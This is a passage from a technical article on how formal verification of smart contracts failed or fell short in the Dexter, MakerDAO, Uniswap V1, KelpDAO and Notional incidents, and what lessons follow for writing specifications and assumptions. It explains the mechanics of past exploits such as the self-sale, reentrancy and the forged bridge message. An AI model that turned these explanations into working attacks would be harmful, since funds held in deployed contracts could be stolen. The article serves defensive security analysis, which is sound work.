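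- **Communication between contracts.** A Tezos contract finishes its own work and then emits a list of operations, such as payments and calls to other contracts, which the blockchain executes afterwards. Mi-Cho-Coq modeled a single contract's run and stopped there. The verifiers could prove that Dexter asked the token contract for the tokens a user had sold, but couldn't state that the tokens arrived.
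- **Behavior over time.** For instance, nobody had proved that a user who deposits money can always take it out later.

Trail of Bits had already found exploits of the second kind in earlier versions of Dexter. camlCase fixed them, but Nomadic Labs acknowledged that its own tool could not have detected them.

### The exchange as seller of its own tokens

Nomadic Labs found the flaw by accident while preparing an upgrade that would change the order in which Tezos executes calls between contracts. Its engineers were reviewing contracts that the change might affect when they came across an unrelated way to take money out of Dexter.

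The flaw was in tokenToXtz, the entrypoint for selling tokens. According to Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021), a caller supplied the number of tokens to sell, the minimum price, a deadline, an address to receive the tez, and the address of the tokens' owner. Dexter calculated the price and emitted two operations. One paid the tez to the named recipient, and the other called the token contract to move the tokens from the named owner to Dexter. If either failed, the whole transaction failed.

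Nothing required the owner to be the person calling Dexter. The only protection was in the token contract, which lets a caller move only tokens that it owns or is authorized to spend. But the token contract's caller was always Dexter, so anyone could sell the tokens of a user who had authorized Dexter to spend them and keep the proceeds. Users were supposed to withdraw the authorization after each trade, but Nomadic Labs found several liquidity providers with small authorizations still in place.

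The larger problem was that the caller could name Dexter itself as the owner. Dexter was always allowed to spend its own tokens, so it would send them to itself, which changed nothing, and pay out tez for them. The constant-product formula gives the amount. If Dexter holds x tez and y tokens, and a seller brings t tokens and receives p tez, then, ignoring the fee,

(x − p)(y + t) = x · y, and therefore p = x · t / (y + t)

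The token contract blocks any transfer of more tokens than the owner has, so t can be at most y. At t = y the formula gives p = x · y / 2y = x / 2, or half of all the tez. In the example below, the exchange starts with 100,000 tez and 50,000 tokens.

| | Tez held | Tokens held | Tokens in Dexter's own records | Tez × tokens held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 billion |
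| After a customer sells 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5 billion |
| After Dexter "sells" its own 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 billion |

In both sales, the price is right and Dexter emits the two operations it should. The proof could have succeeded only if the formal specification, like the code, allowed the owner to be anyone. Yet when Nomadic Labs explained the order of payments in 2020, it described the tokens as coming "from the caller". That may have been a simplification for readers, but it is also how most people would picture a sale. This code would not have met a specification that required the tokens to come from the caller.

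Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (2021) repeated the 2020 warning about unsound specifications and added that "our words have proven prophetic". The verification tool's limits also contributed to the failure. One property that Nomadic Labs had wanted to prove but couldn't express was that Dexter receives the tokens a user sells. This is false when Dexter is the seller. A tool that could follow the call into the token contract would have exposed the flaw even if nobody had thought about theft.

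Nomadic Labs told camlCase about the flaw and waited to publish it until public discussion could no longer harm users. In the meantime, rescuers used the flaw to take the money out of the contract and return it to its owners. When Nomadic Labs announced the flaw on February 20, 2021, it said that all the funds were safe. It later explained that the only safe value for the owner parameter would have been the caller's own address, so the parameter had no use. It advised programmers not to let users move value to or from third parties unless the contract requires it.

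A reviewer can apply this advice systematically by checking what happens when each address parameter holds the address of the caller, another user, or the contract itself. Dexter's sale function had two such parameters, so there were nine combinations to consider.

### The proofs of Dexter 2

A team led by Nomadic Labs rewrote the contract as Dexter 2 and invited the community to examine the new specification as well as the code. The rewrite moved the record of who owns the pool into a separate liquidity token contract. Dexter 2 went through several rounds of verification. Nomadic Labs again proved that the functions met their specification, and later added some safety properties.

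Runtime Verification's *Dexter 2's Formal Verification* (2021) describes a proof in two layers. The company's engineers first proved on paper that certain invariants hold if each function behaves as specified. They then used K-Michelson, a definition of Michelson in the K framework, to check by machine that the bytecode of each function met its specification. They found no errors introduced by the compiler. Their most important invariant was that the price of a liquidity share, measured in tez and tokens, never decreases, which is the share-value property that nobody proved for Balancer's stable pools.

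The invariant would have ruled out the theft from Dexter 1, provided that it referred to the tokens the exchange actually holds. The exchange also keeps its own count to save on fees, and in that count the self-sale looks like any other trade, with half the tez gone and twice as many tokens in the pool. An invariant about the contract's records alone would therefore have held despite the theft. Linking the records to real balances requires assumptions about the token contract, and Runtime Verification published a list of them for users to check.

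Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters (2022), at Aarhus University, moved the reasoning about several contracts into Coq. This was difficult because running one contract can trigger others, which can trigger more. A trade between two kinds of token on Dexter 2 involves six contracts. They first proved that, in any state the blockchain can reach, the calls that contract B has received from contract A are exactly the calls that A has sent to B and the blockchain has executed. This theorem let them prove facts about each contract separately, in terms of the messages it sends or receives, and then combine those facts.

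They proved two such results about Dexter 2. When no transfers are waiting, the main contract's recorded tez balance equals its actual balance. And if the main contract and the liquidity token contract start with the same number of shares and point to each other, their share counts agree whenever no message between them is waiting. Both results hold regardless of the order in which the blockchain executes calls, so an upgrade like the one that led to the discovery of the first flaw could not invalidate them.

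Nielsen and colleagues proved no corresponding theorem about the tokens on sale. Dexter 2 has to work with many token contracts that other people wrote, and the researchers saw little point in verifying just one. The count that the self-sale would have made false therefore still depends on outside code. The proofs apply to a new implementation in Coq, which the three researchers believe matches the original. They generated code that can run on Tezos from this implementation, but they proved nothing directly about the code that was already running there.

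They also proved, for almost every entrypoint, when it succeeds, how it changes the contract's records, and which operations it emits. While doing this, they found contradictions in the informal specification and several places where it disagreed with the code. Some of these flaws would have led to vulnerabilities similar to those in Dexter 1 if a programmer had followed the specification. The developers confirmed that the specification was wrong and the code was right.

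This happened after the theft risk in Dexter 1 had become public, with expert teams on both sides and a specification published so that people could check it. If the verifiers had treated the specification as the authority and told the programmers to correct the code, they might have reintroduced a vulnerability like the one in Dexter 1. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that people should write specifications alongside the formal version, but that one team should not do all of the work. The flaws came to light because the code and text differed, whereas in Dexter 1 the code matched the formal specification, so the same comparison did not reveal the problem.

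### MakerDAO's unguarded auctions

MakerDAO's protocol issues DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, to people who deposit collateral. In 2019 its developers were preparing Multi-Collateral Dai, a new version that accepted more kinds of collateral. It had a separate contract for each of its three kinds of auction. The flip contract sold the collateral of borrowers whose loans had become unsafe. The flap contract sold surplus DAI for MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, and the flop contract sold new MKR to cover losses. Each contract had a function named kick that started an auction.

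On August 28, 2019, a researcher reported a critical bug in `flip.kick` through MakerDAO's bug bounty program. lucash-dev (2019) explained in *Steal ALL collateral during liquidation by exploiting lack of validation in `flip.kick`* that the function had no access control, so anyone could start an auction and state an opening bid that nobody had paid. This mattered most if MakerDAO shut down. A contract called End would then cancel the running auctions and refund the bidders in newly issued DAI, without checking that the recorded bids had been paid. With enough free DAI, an attacker could have claimed all the collateral that End was holding for users.

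CoinDesk's *MakerDAO Bounty Program Catches 'Critical' Bug Before Launch* reported that more than 10% of the system's collateral was at risk, without explaining why this differed from lucash-dev's figure. No user had money in the system yet. MakerDAO fixed the bug by September 26, paid a $50,000 bounty, and launched the system on November 18.

The flap.kick function had the same gap. In *Smart Contract Audit Report*, an audit for the security firm PeckShield, Wu and Jiang (2019) pointed out that the third function, flop.kick, did check its caller. They rated the missing checks as high severity and recommended that only MakerDAO's own contracts be able to start auctions. Comparing three functions that do the same job takes little effort, and here it reveals the missing checks.

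### Whether anyone had proved flip.kick

MakerDAO was among the first major projects to use formal verification, and had verified the core of the new system before it turned to the auctions. A month before the bug report, the Maker Foundation's *MCD Bug Bounty Announcement and Security Roadmap Update* (2019) said that verification of several parts, including the auction contracts and the emergency shutdown module, "has been largely completed". MakerDAO's later *Formal Verification* page lists "Auction contracts" among finished work, but neither statement mentions flip.kick.

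The specification is in a public repository, DappHub's *k-dss*, which sets out to describe how each function of each contract succeeds or reverts. DappHub illustrates the format with heal, a function that cancels DAI against bad debt. The entry lists four stored numbers, each of which falls by the same amount. It also lists the conditions for success: the caller must be on a list of authorized addresses, and none of the results may be too large or too small to store. A tool called klab turns the entry into two claims about the bytecode:

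1. If all the conditions hold, the function succeeds and changes the stored numbers as described.
2. If any condition fails, the function reverts.

The K prover then checks both claims.

If the entry for flip.kick had contained the same condition on the caller as heal, the second claim would have required a stranger's call to revert. Such a call succeeded in the real code, so the proof of that claim would have failed and somebody would have noticed. MakerDAO therefore had not proved both claims for flip.kick, had proved them for a different version of the code, or had a specification that let anyone start an auction.

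The published record doesn't settle which of these happened. "Largely completed" could mean that some functions had no proof. One of the 14 findings in *MC Dai*, Trail of Bits' August 2019 security review, was that "k-dss is out of sync with other repositories", so the proof may have covered a different version of the code. If the proof was complete and up to date, the specification copied the mistake in the code, as in Dexter. The record therefore shows that a project with an extensive verification program had a critical bug in a contract it listed as verified, but not that flip.kick itself had been verified.

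MakerDAO knew that proofs about single functions were not enough. In its July update, the Maker Foundation overstated what formal verification does, writing that it guarantees that the bytecode reflects the developer's intentions. But the Foundation also wrote that the method "does not protect against logical errors" and is limited to single transactions. MakerDAO hired three outside firms partly for this reason. In its brief, *MCD Security Audit*, it asked auditors to take a higher-level view and assume that function bodies behaved as k-dss specified. This saves time, but an auditor who follows the brief accepts whatever the specification permits. PeckShield found the missing checks by reading the functions. None of the titles of Trail of Bits' 14 findings mentions those checks.

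Lundfall, one of the verifiers, had described the danger in general terms in a set of slides, *Formal verification*, asking how well a specification resists "adversarial code", meaning code that passes the specification but is otherwise faulty. A complete functional specification resists such code well. Any program that meets it gives the same results as the original, so a malicious programmer cannot hide anything in it. But if the original is faulty, every program that meets the specification has the same fault.

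### Proving properties of the whole system

Lundfall also explained that once every function has a proved specification, a verifier can prove invariants of the whole system by induction from those specifications, without looking at the bytecode again. Runtime Verification's proof for Dexter 2 has this structure.

Bernardi and colleagues went straight to such invariants when they examined MakerDAO's test release. One of their general rules, which they call Aggregated Ledger Integrity, requires that a contract's records add up to what it really holds. For a simplified auction contract it reads:

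sum of the payments recorded for all auctions = tokens held by the auction contract

Starting an auction with an invented bid raises the left side of the ledger rule but doesn't change the right side. This is how the rule exposed the bug in flap.kick, whose programmers had expected every opening bid to be zero. The rule doesn't depend on anyone realizing that starting an auction needs authorization. According to the paper, an access control rule would also have caught the bug, but only if somebody had realized this first.

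The critical bug in flip.kick is harder to express this way, because one contract recorded the invented bid and another turned it into DAI. A suitable property would be that End never refunds more DAI than bidders have paid. Proving that requires a model of both contracts and of everything that can happen to an auction between the opening bid and the shutdown.

MakerDAO commissioned a model of this breadth from Runtime Verification. According to MakerDAO's *Audit Reports*, it describes the high-level behavior of the core system in K and includes the bugs that auditors and bounty hunters had found, to test whether the model can detect similar ones. A random tester generates sequences of transactions and checks them against the system's properties. In October 2019 the Maker Foundation expected the work to finish around the end of November, after the planned launch (*MCD Security Roadmap Update*,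 2019). Proofs of properties that hold across all functions of a contract came later. Barry and Kirstein (2022) recount in *When Invariants Aren't* that MakerDAO's engineers began writing specifications for Certora's prover in June 2021, and that one property they tried to prove, a famous equation about DAI's debt, turned out to be false.

### What each approach costs

The effort required for function-level proofs is more predictable. Nielsen and colleagues found them straightforward and largely automated them, while Dexter's took Nomadic Labs six person-weeks, including the specification. But because the specification describes everything each function does, nearly every change to the code requires a change to the specification and a new proof. A team in a hurry to launch can fall behind, as MakerDAO's did. Someone also has to read the specification to see what it allows. To find Dexter's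 flaw, a reviewer would have had to notice that a check was missing from its 775 lines.

System-level properties are short, and they still apply after most rewrites of the code. But someone has to think of them, and proving them can take a lot of work. Nielsen and colleagues' development was about 5,000 lines long, including the implementation and the machinery for reasoning about communicating contracts. Runtime Verification saved effort by proving its Dexter 2 invariants on paper, which leaves room for human error in the part of the argument that matters most to depositors. When a property concerns one contract, an automatic prover can greatly reduce the work. Bernardi and colleagues reported a verification time of 15 minutes for MakerDAO, not including the time people spent stating the rules.

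If a project can afford only one kind of specification at first, the Dexter and MakerDAO cases suggest starting with a few system-level properties about who can lose what. Each of these bugs breaks a rule that can be stated in one sentence, without knowing in advance which function is at fault. The functional specification is still worth writing afterwards, because a contract could satisfy its invariants by never paying anyone. Specifying exactly when a withdrawal succeeds and what it pays rules that out.

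## Stating assumptions about tokens, prices and operators: Uniswap V1 and KelpDAO

If a proof assumes something false about the contract's environment, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't show that the contract meets its specification. This can happen without any change to the code or the proof, so no tool gives a warning. Dexter's verifiers knew that their tool could not follow a call into the token contract, and they published that limit. Other assumptions go unnoticed because they concern things designers take for granted, such as how tokens move, what a price means or who runs a server.

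### The well-behaved token

Uniswap V1, the first version of the Uniswap exchange, has a separate contract for each token, which trades that token against ether using the constant-product formula. Anyone can create a contract for any ERC-20 token, and nobody can change its code afterwards.

Erins (2019), in *Formal Verification and Incentive Simulation as Necessary Complements in Smart Contract Security*, describes an early verification of V1 with KEVM, the K definition of Ethereum's virtual machine. It covered the mathematical model, x · y = k, and the implementation of four functions: two that add and remove liquidity, and two that sell tokens to customers for ether. The proof assumed that the token contract was "well-behaved". Spelled out, that might mean:

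1. A successful transfer of v tokens lowers the sender's balance by v and raises the recipient's by v.
2. A failed transfer changes nothing.
3. Balances change only through transfers.
4. No outside code runs during a transfer.

ConsenSys Diligence's *Uniswap audit* (April 2019) warned about tokens that break the fourth condition. If a token contract calls an attacker-controlled address during a transfer, the attacker can take all the ether and tokens in that token's exchange. The auditors pointed out that such a token need not be malicious and can comply fully with ERC-20. The obvious examples were tokens that follow ERC-777, a newer standard compatible with ERC-20. An ERC-777 token calls the sender before each transfer and the recipient after it, so that either can react or refuse. Some regulated tokens also call a controller, for example to check a customer's identity.

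When V1 buys tokens, it calculates the price, sends ether to the seller, and then calls the token contract to collect the tokens. This order is dangerous with an ERC-777 token, which calls the seller before transferring the tokens. If the seller is a contract, it can use this call to start another sale after the exchange has paid but before it has received any tokens. The exchange prices the new sale from its current reserves, which are missing the tokens from the first sale.

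Let E be the exchange's ether and T its tokens. Ignoring the fee, a sale of a tokens pays a · E / (T + a) and leaves E · T / (T + a) ether. Normally T then rises to T + a, which makes the next sale less profitable. When the sales are nested inside one another, T stays the same until the last payment has gone out. OpenZeppelin demonstrated this publicly in 2019 with an exchange that held 30 ether and 5,000 tokens. The attacker sold it 7,000 tokens in 20 parts of 350, which, without a fee, leaves

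30 · (5,000 / 5,350)²⁰ ≈ 7.75 ether

| Ignoring the fee | Ordinary sales | Nested sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ether paid for the first 350 tokens | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Ether paid for the second 350 tokens | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| Ether paid for all 7,000 tokens | 17.50 | 22.25 |
| Ether left in the exchange | 12.50 | 7.75 |
| Tokens in the exchange at the end | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Ether × tokens | 150,000 | about 93,000 |

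OpenZeppelin's published figures are slightly lower, as expected with a trading fee. Reentrancy yielded about 22.19 ether, over 27% more than the 17.44 from trading normally. The last row of the table shows that x · y = k, the equation at the center of the proof, no longer held.

The four functions that Erins lists as proved do not include those that customers use to sell tokens to the exchange. If the list is complete, nobody had proved the function used in the demonstration, which was a second gap besides the false assumption. Extending the proof to that function would not have helped, because the proof would still have assumed that tokens never call back.

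Changing the order of payments would not have been enough either. V1's function for trading one token for another already collects the seller's tokens before sending any ether. ConsenSys Diligence found that an attacker could exploit this function too, because it calculates the ether payment before the token contract makes its call. In the auditors' example, the attack leaves a pool of 100 ether and 100 tokens with about 0.1 ether and 0.4 tokens. The auditors recommended a lock on every trading function to prevent anyone from starting a second trade during the first.

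### From warning to theft

ConsenSys Diligence also checked whether the assumption was true at the time. It used an automated search of every token on Uniswap to find transfer code that calls another contract, then reviewed the matches by hand. The matches included several regulated tokens, but holders of those tokens already had to trust their controllers. The firm found no token that would let an arbitrary attacker steal from a pool with significant funds. It concluded that no funds were at serious risk yet, but that adding an ERC-777 token might change that.

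That search could cover only tokens that existed in early 2019. Later, somebody opened an exchange for imBTC, a bitcoin-backed ERC-777 token, and others deposited money in it. In April 2020, a year after the warning, attackers used reentrancy to drain the exchange. DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH* put the loss at about $300,000, while SiliconANGLE (2020) reported estimates of up to $1.1 million. The lower figure fits better with The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020), which gave a total of $25.3 million for this theft and a much larger one the next day.

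Depositors had little chance of knowing that the proof did not cover their deposits. Uniswap had said that it did not support ERC-777, but according to DeFi Rate, it did not tell users this on its website. The Block noted that Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum contracts, labeled both ERC-20 and ERC-777 tokens as ERC-20. The experts knew about the problem, but nobody was responsible for checking new exchanges for it.

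The second theft was from dForce's lending protocol, Lendf.Me, which had begun to accept imBTC as collateral. Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* explains that the hacker used reentrancy to create a false record of collateral, then withdrew nearly all the other assets on the platform. The Block's account mentions no formal proof of Lendf.Me, and nobody appears to have published one, so this is a related theft and not a failure of verification. The hacker returned the assets after negotiating with dForce through Ethereum transactions, according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal 25 Million in Hours*.

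Lendf.Me lost about 80 times as much as Uniswap's depositors did to the same kind of token, because the two systems separated their money differently. A bad token on V1 endangers only its own exchange. A lending protocol lends all its assets against all the collateral it accepts, so one token that breaks the assumption puts everyone's deposits at risk.

Erins considers how a prover might have found the attack on V1. One could replace the token with a stand-in that has the right functions but may do anything when called, and have the solver search for harmful behavior. The number of cases grows too quickly for this to work in practice.

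It takes less work to require, as Bräm and colleagues do, that invariants hold wherever control leaves the contract. Their verifier handles Vyper, the language V1 is written in, and after an outside call it assumes only that the invariant still holds. Suppose the invariant is that the product of the reserves is at least k. The function that pays out ether for tokens fails the check before the call, because the contract has sent the ether but not yet received the tokens. The token-for-token function passes that check but fails later, when it sends an amount of ether calculated from reserves that may have since changed. The verifier can find both problems even if the specification's writer doesn't know about ERC-777.

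### KelpDAO and the verifier that signed a false message

Some assumptions concern people and machines outside the blockchain. A bridge moves tokens between blockchains. KelpDAO had a bridge for rsETH, its token backed by staked ether, and kept a reserve of rsETH in a contract on Ethereum. That contract released tokens when it received a verified message that somebody had locked the same amount on another chain.

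A contract on Ethereum cannot read other blockchains, so it has to rely on an outside party to report what happens on them. KelpDAO used LayerZero, a messaging protocol in which each application chooses one or more verifiers. A verifier is a service that signs a message after confirming the corresponding event on the other chain. KelpDAO's configuration required only one signature, from the verifier run by LayerZero Labs, the company that develops the protocol.

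On April 18, 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, using a message about a deposit that had never happened. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to March 6, when the attackers tricked one of the company's developers into running malicious software. They used the developer's access to reach two of the servers that supplied the verifier with data from other blockchains. They altered the software on those servers to send false data to the verifier while still sending accurate data to the company's monitoring tools. Then they overwhelmed an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier dependent on the two compromised servers. The verifier signed the false message, and the contract on Ethereum released the tokens. Security firms that investigated the attack attributed it to North Korea.

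The argument that the bridge was safe has two steps:

released ⇒ signed (the contract ensures this)

signed ⇒ locked on the other chain (an assumption about the verifier)

Together, the two steps imply that the contract releases only tokens that somebody has locked, as rsETH holders needed. The first step held throughout the theft, but the second failed.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) confirms that auditors had reviewed KelpDAO's contracts, but there is no published claim of a formal proof. A proof about the contract alone would have had to assume the second step, and would have offered no more protection than the audits did.

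The bridge needed the assumption that the verifier signs only true messages, which covers the data as well as the key. Runtime Verification described the money as sitting "behind a single key", and a team writing down its assumptions might well have put "nobody steals the verifier's signing key". According to LayerZero Labs, nobody stole it. The signing service used the real key to sign what the altered servers had reported, because its design "assumed its RPC layer was honest". RPC is the interface through which programs query a blockchain.

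The company's report divides the bridge's defenses into five layers and names who was responsible for each. In simplified form:

| Layer | Responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers that must sign | KelpDAO | Failed, since there was only one |
| Waiting until an event on the other chain is final | Verifier's operator | Had no effect, because the event was invented |
| Keeping the signing keys safe | Verifier's operator | Held |
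| Protecting the verifier's sources of data | Verifier's operator | Failed |
| Checking the signature | Contract | Held |

Anyone could have drawn up the first two columns before the theft. Accounts differ on how KelpDAO came to use the setting in the top row. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* describes it as a common default that KelpDAO chose at deployment and never revisited. LayerZero Labs reports that KelpDAO had required two verifiers and later reduced the number to one. LayerZero's account is more specific, but the company ran the compromised verifier and has a reason to stress its customer's choice. Either way, an ordinary code audit would not have covered the number of verifiers, and apparently nobody had to justify it.

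The false message also undermined an assumption at Aave, a lending protocol that accepted rsETH as collateral and valued it on the basis that ether backed it. The attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens there and borrowed ether worth $190 million. Aave's contracts also worked as designed, yet OpenZeppelin put the protocol's possible losses at between $123 million and $230 million. The same verifier approved a second false message, for another 40,000 rsETH, but Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO* reports that KelpDAO's emergency signers blocked it.

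### Prices and votes

An attacker doesn't need to break in if the rules let an ordinary participant make an assumption false. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean* (Sorensen, 2026) lists contracts that behaved "as written" but had poor specifications. Two of the largest losses on the list happened in 2022, and Sorensen does not present either contract as formally verified.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending protocol, lost about $116 million to a trader who built up large positions and borrowed against them at inflated oracle prices. The oracles correctly reported the market price, but the loans were safe only if the collateral could also be sold for roughly that price. That is a much stronger assumption when one trader can move the market.

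Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-pegged token, lost about $77 million through its voting system. An attacker used a flash loan to acquire a supermajority of votes and passed a proposal through an emergency procedure. The attack would have satisfied a specification that only a supermajority may approve spending. But the designers had also relied on large voters having a lasting stake in the protocol, and a flash loan is repaid within one transaction.

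Dave, Sjöberg and Sun (2021), in *Towards Verified Price Oracles for Decentralized Exchange Protocols*, tried to replace an assumption about prices with a theorem. They started from a theft in February 2020 at bZx, a lending protocol that took its prices from an exchange. The attacker used a flash loan to raise the price of a dollar token on that exchange, and bought more of the token elsewhere at a normal price. bZx then accepted the tokens, which had cost the attacker 4,418 ether, as collateral for a loan of 6,796 ether.

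Dave and colleagues wrote a Uniswap-style exchange and proved in Coq a lower bound on what it costs to distort its price. If the exchange holds R of the token that the attacker pays in, raising the price by a fraction ε costs

C(ε) = R · (√(1 + ε) + 1/√(1 + ε) − 2)

Doubling the price means ε = 1, which gives about 0.121 · R. That is roughly $36,400 for a pool with $300,000 on one side, and $364,000 for a pool ten times larger. A lender could use this figure to decide how much to lend against a given pool's price. The bound is closer to the running code than most economic results, because the compiler produces both the Coq model and the bytecode from the same source. However, the proof of the compiler was still incomplete.

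In calculating the attacker's loss, the theorem assumes that the tokens the attacker received are worth the outside market price. But an attacker who can sell those tokens back to the same pool before anybody else trades loses little beyond fees. The calculated loss is therefore a poor guide to an attack within a single transaction. Dave and colleagues mention that Uniswap's second version addressed this by reporting an average price over time. To move that average, the attacker has to keep the price distorted while other traders have a chance to profit from correcting it.

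### Proofs and simulations of incentives

Uniswap's design also depends on liquidity providers finding deposits worthwhile and on traders correcting the price when it drifts from the market. Writing with Gauntlet, a company that simulates financial protocols, Erins distinguished correctness, which is whether the code follows the intended model, from effectiveness, which is whether the model gives people an incentive to behave as the designers want. Erins argued that formal verification helps with some aspects of correctness but does little for effectiveness. For example, a prover cannot determine how high the trading fee should be.

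The alternative is agent-based simulation, in which programs act as traders and liquidity providers over many rounds. Erins also tried to have a solver discover the agents' possible moves from the contract's code. On a 2013 laptop, the solver took 30 minutes to find a valid way to add liquidity, seven hours to find a way to remove it and eight hours to find a swap. A search for the most profitable trade had not finished after 24 hours. Almost all the time went on multiplication, since multiplying two 256-bit numbers can require some 65,000 variables. To get these results, Erins had to remove the calls to other contracts and keep the token balances inside the exchange. The simplified exchange could not have had the reentrancy flaw, so anyone using it would again have assumed well-behaved tokens.

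*An Analysis of Uniswap Markets* (Chitra, Chiang and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that, under common conditions, the price in a constant-product market must stay close to the outside price. It also reports a large simulation in which Uniswap remained stable under a wide range of market conditions. The researchers were from Gauntlet, which has a commercial interest in simulation.

Others have since checked part of this mathematics by machine. Pusceddu and Bartoletti (2024), in *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover*, proved a formula for what a trader gains from a swap:

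gain = (y · q − x · p) · (1 − s)

The trader pays in x tokens with an outside price of p and receives y tokens with an outside price of q. The last factor accounts for a trader who also owns a share s of the pool and so loses that share of whatever they take from it.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 dollars, but ether sells for 2,500 dollars elsewhere. A trader who sells the pool about 9.54 ether receives about 26,139 dollars for ether worth about 23,861 dollars at the outside price, and so gains about 2,277 dollars. After the trade, the pool's price is exactly 2,500 dollars. Pusceddu and Bartoletti proved that in a pool without fees, the swap that brings the price into line with the outside market always earns the most. A trader who owned 40% of the pool would make the same swap and gain 1,366 dollars.

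This answers part of Erins's objection, because it is a computer-checked theorem about incentives. It explains why the pool's price follows the market if traders seek the largest gain and know the outside price. Whether real traders behave this way, and how soon, is again an assumption about the environment. The model also uses exact real numbers and has no fee, so it could not be used to find a rounding flaw like Balancer's or to set the fee. Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente have extended this work to fee mechanisms, but Sorensen still regards specifying a financial protocol's economics as largely an open problem.

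Simulations can include slow, careless or poorly informed traders, which is hard to do in a theorem. But a simulation covers only the behavior that somebody programmed, so one of V1 with ordinary traders and tokens would have run for years without a theft. A team can therefore use a proof to establish what follows from a given kind of behavior, and a simulation fitted to market data to help judge how far real users depart from it.

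### Writing assumptions down and keeping them true

Runtime Verification recommends listing every party a system trusts, every guarantee it should provide, and the guarantees that fail if a given party is dishonest or compromised. The company sells this kind of modeling, but a team can start without mathematics. OpenZeppelin suggests asking, for each component outside the blockchain, what the worst outcome would be if an attacker controlled it. For KelpDAO's verifier, that outcome was the loss of the bridge's reserve.

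Each assumption in such a list should be specific enough that someone could find it to be false. "Tokens are well-behaved" is too vague, but ConsenSys Diligence was able to search for exceptions to "no outside code runs during a transfer." The list should also include who could make each assumption false. Some assumptions can't be broken by anyone, such as Baek's upper limit on the amount of ether in existence. Those that strangers can break for profit need the most attention.

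| Assumption | Who can make it false | Who should watch it | Weaker assumption to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside code runs during a transfer | Anyone who writes or lists a token | Whoever approves tokens | The exchange's lock works, whatever the token does |
| The verifier signs only true messages | Anyone who controls the verifier or its data | The bridge's owner and the verifier's operator | At least one of several independent verifiers signs only true messages |
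| Collateral would sell for about the reported price | Any trader with enough money | The lender's risk managers | The average price over a set period is within a stated margin |
| Large voters have a lasting stake | Anyone who can borrow voting tokens | Whoever maintains the voting rules | Voters held their tokens before the proposal appeared |

Each listed assumption needs a named person who must review it when a specified event occurs. Balancer's programmers had written their assumption about scaling factors in a comment, but the comment had no effect when colleagues later added exchange rates to those factors. An assumption about tokens needs review when a new token is listed, and one about a bridge needs review whenever the verifiers change. On Uniswap V1, anyone could list a token without permission, so nobody was in a position to check the assumption first. The developers' only reliable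 option was to write code that did not need it.

Weakening an assumption in this way usually has drawbacks. ConsenSys Diligence expected its lock to make each trade slightly more expensive. Locks can also fail, and a compiler error later broke those in some of Curve's pools. Extra verifiers can make a bridge less dependable. On LayerZero, a message fails if any required verifier does not sign. With three required verifiers, an attacker must deceive all three to steal, but an outage at one stops the bridge. If any two of the three are enough, the bridge survives one outage, but an attacker needs to deceive only two.

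These numbers also depend on the assumption that the verifiers fail independently. Two verifiers that read the same compromised servers would both have signed the false message. LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as an application's only required verifier, and plans to raise the protocol's default to at least three verifiers. Its own verifier has to compare data from several providers, hosting environments and regions. An application's owner can still choose a single verifier from another company, because the protocol accepts any configuration.

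## Testing the specification: Notional's faulty rule and the DAI equation

A team can choose the right property, state its assumptions, and still make a mistake when writing the property in the prover's language. Specifications have bugs for the same reasons programs do, but the bugs are harder to notice. Faulty code sooner or later does something visibly wrong, whereas a faulty rule may just be easier to pass, and then the prover reports success. Kirstein (2022), in *Bad Proofs in Formal Verification*, warned developers that such proofs create false confidence and can lead them to deploy code too early.

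### Notional's check for the double count

Notional is a fixed-rate lending protocol on Ethereum. It limits how much an account may borrow based on the account's free collateral, the amount beyond the minimum its debts require. The contract calculates this using a list of the currencies the account holds. Version 2 also offered a special portfolio type, mainly for market makers, with one main currency recorded separately from the list.

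The contract counted the main currency and then everything on the list, so a currency that appeared in both places was counted twice. The deposit function prevented this by adding a currency to the list only if it was not already the main one. But when a user switched main currencies, the contract did not take the new one off the list. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* traces the result, shown here for a deposit of 1,000 DAI.

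| | Main currency | Other currencies on the list | DAI counted as collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing ether as the main currency | Ether | None | 0 |
| After depositing 1,000 DAI | Ether | DAI | 1,000 |
| After changing the main currency to DAI | DAI | DAI | 2,000 |

An account in the last state could borrow more than its collateral was worth. A researcher reported the flaw on January 7, 2022, and showed on a local copy of the blockchain that an attacker could take all 26.2 million DAI in Notional's DAI market. Notional disabled the function in under an hour, and no user lost money. It paid the researcher $1 million and 100,000 NOTE, its token. Only four accounts, all controlled by Notional's team, had ever used the function. The proposed fix was to stop accounts from changing their main currency at all, a feature that had no valid use, like the owner parameter in Dexter's sale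 function.

Three audit firms had reviewed the affected code. Notional's *Audits* dates Certora's verification of version 2 to November 2021, two months before the report. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, the verification included a check "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability", but because of human error the check "was not properly constructed". Notional gave no details and said that Certora would explain the mistake in its own report. The check may have been vacuous, tested the wrong property, or relied on an assumption that excluded the dangerous case.

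Unlike Balancer's specification, which lacked the property that mattered, Notional's included a rule meant to guard against the danger, but the rule was faulty. A suitable one-line invariant is that an account's main currency is never on its list of other currencies. The last row of the table violates this invariant, so a prover checking a correctly written version would have returned the change of main currency as a counterexample.

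An easy way to test whether a check catches a specific fault is to put that fault into the code and see whether the check fails. In Notional's case, somebody could have tested the rule by removing the safeguard from the deposit function. If the rule had still passed, they would have known that it did not work.

### Rules that check nothing

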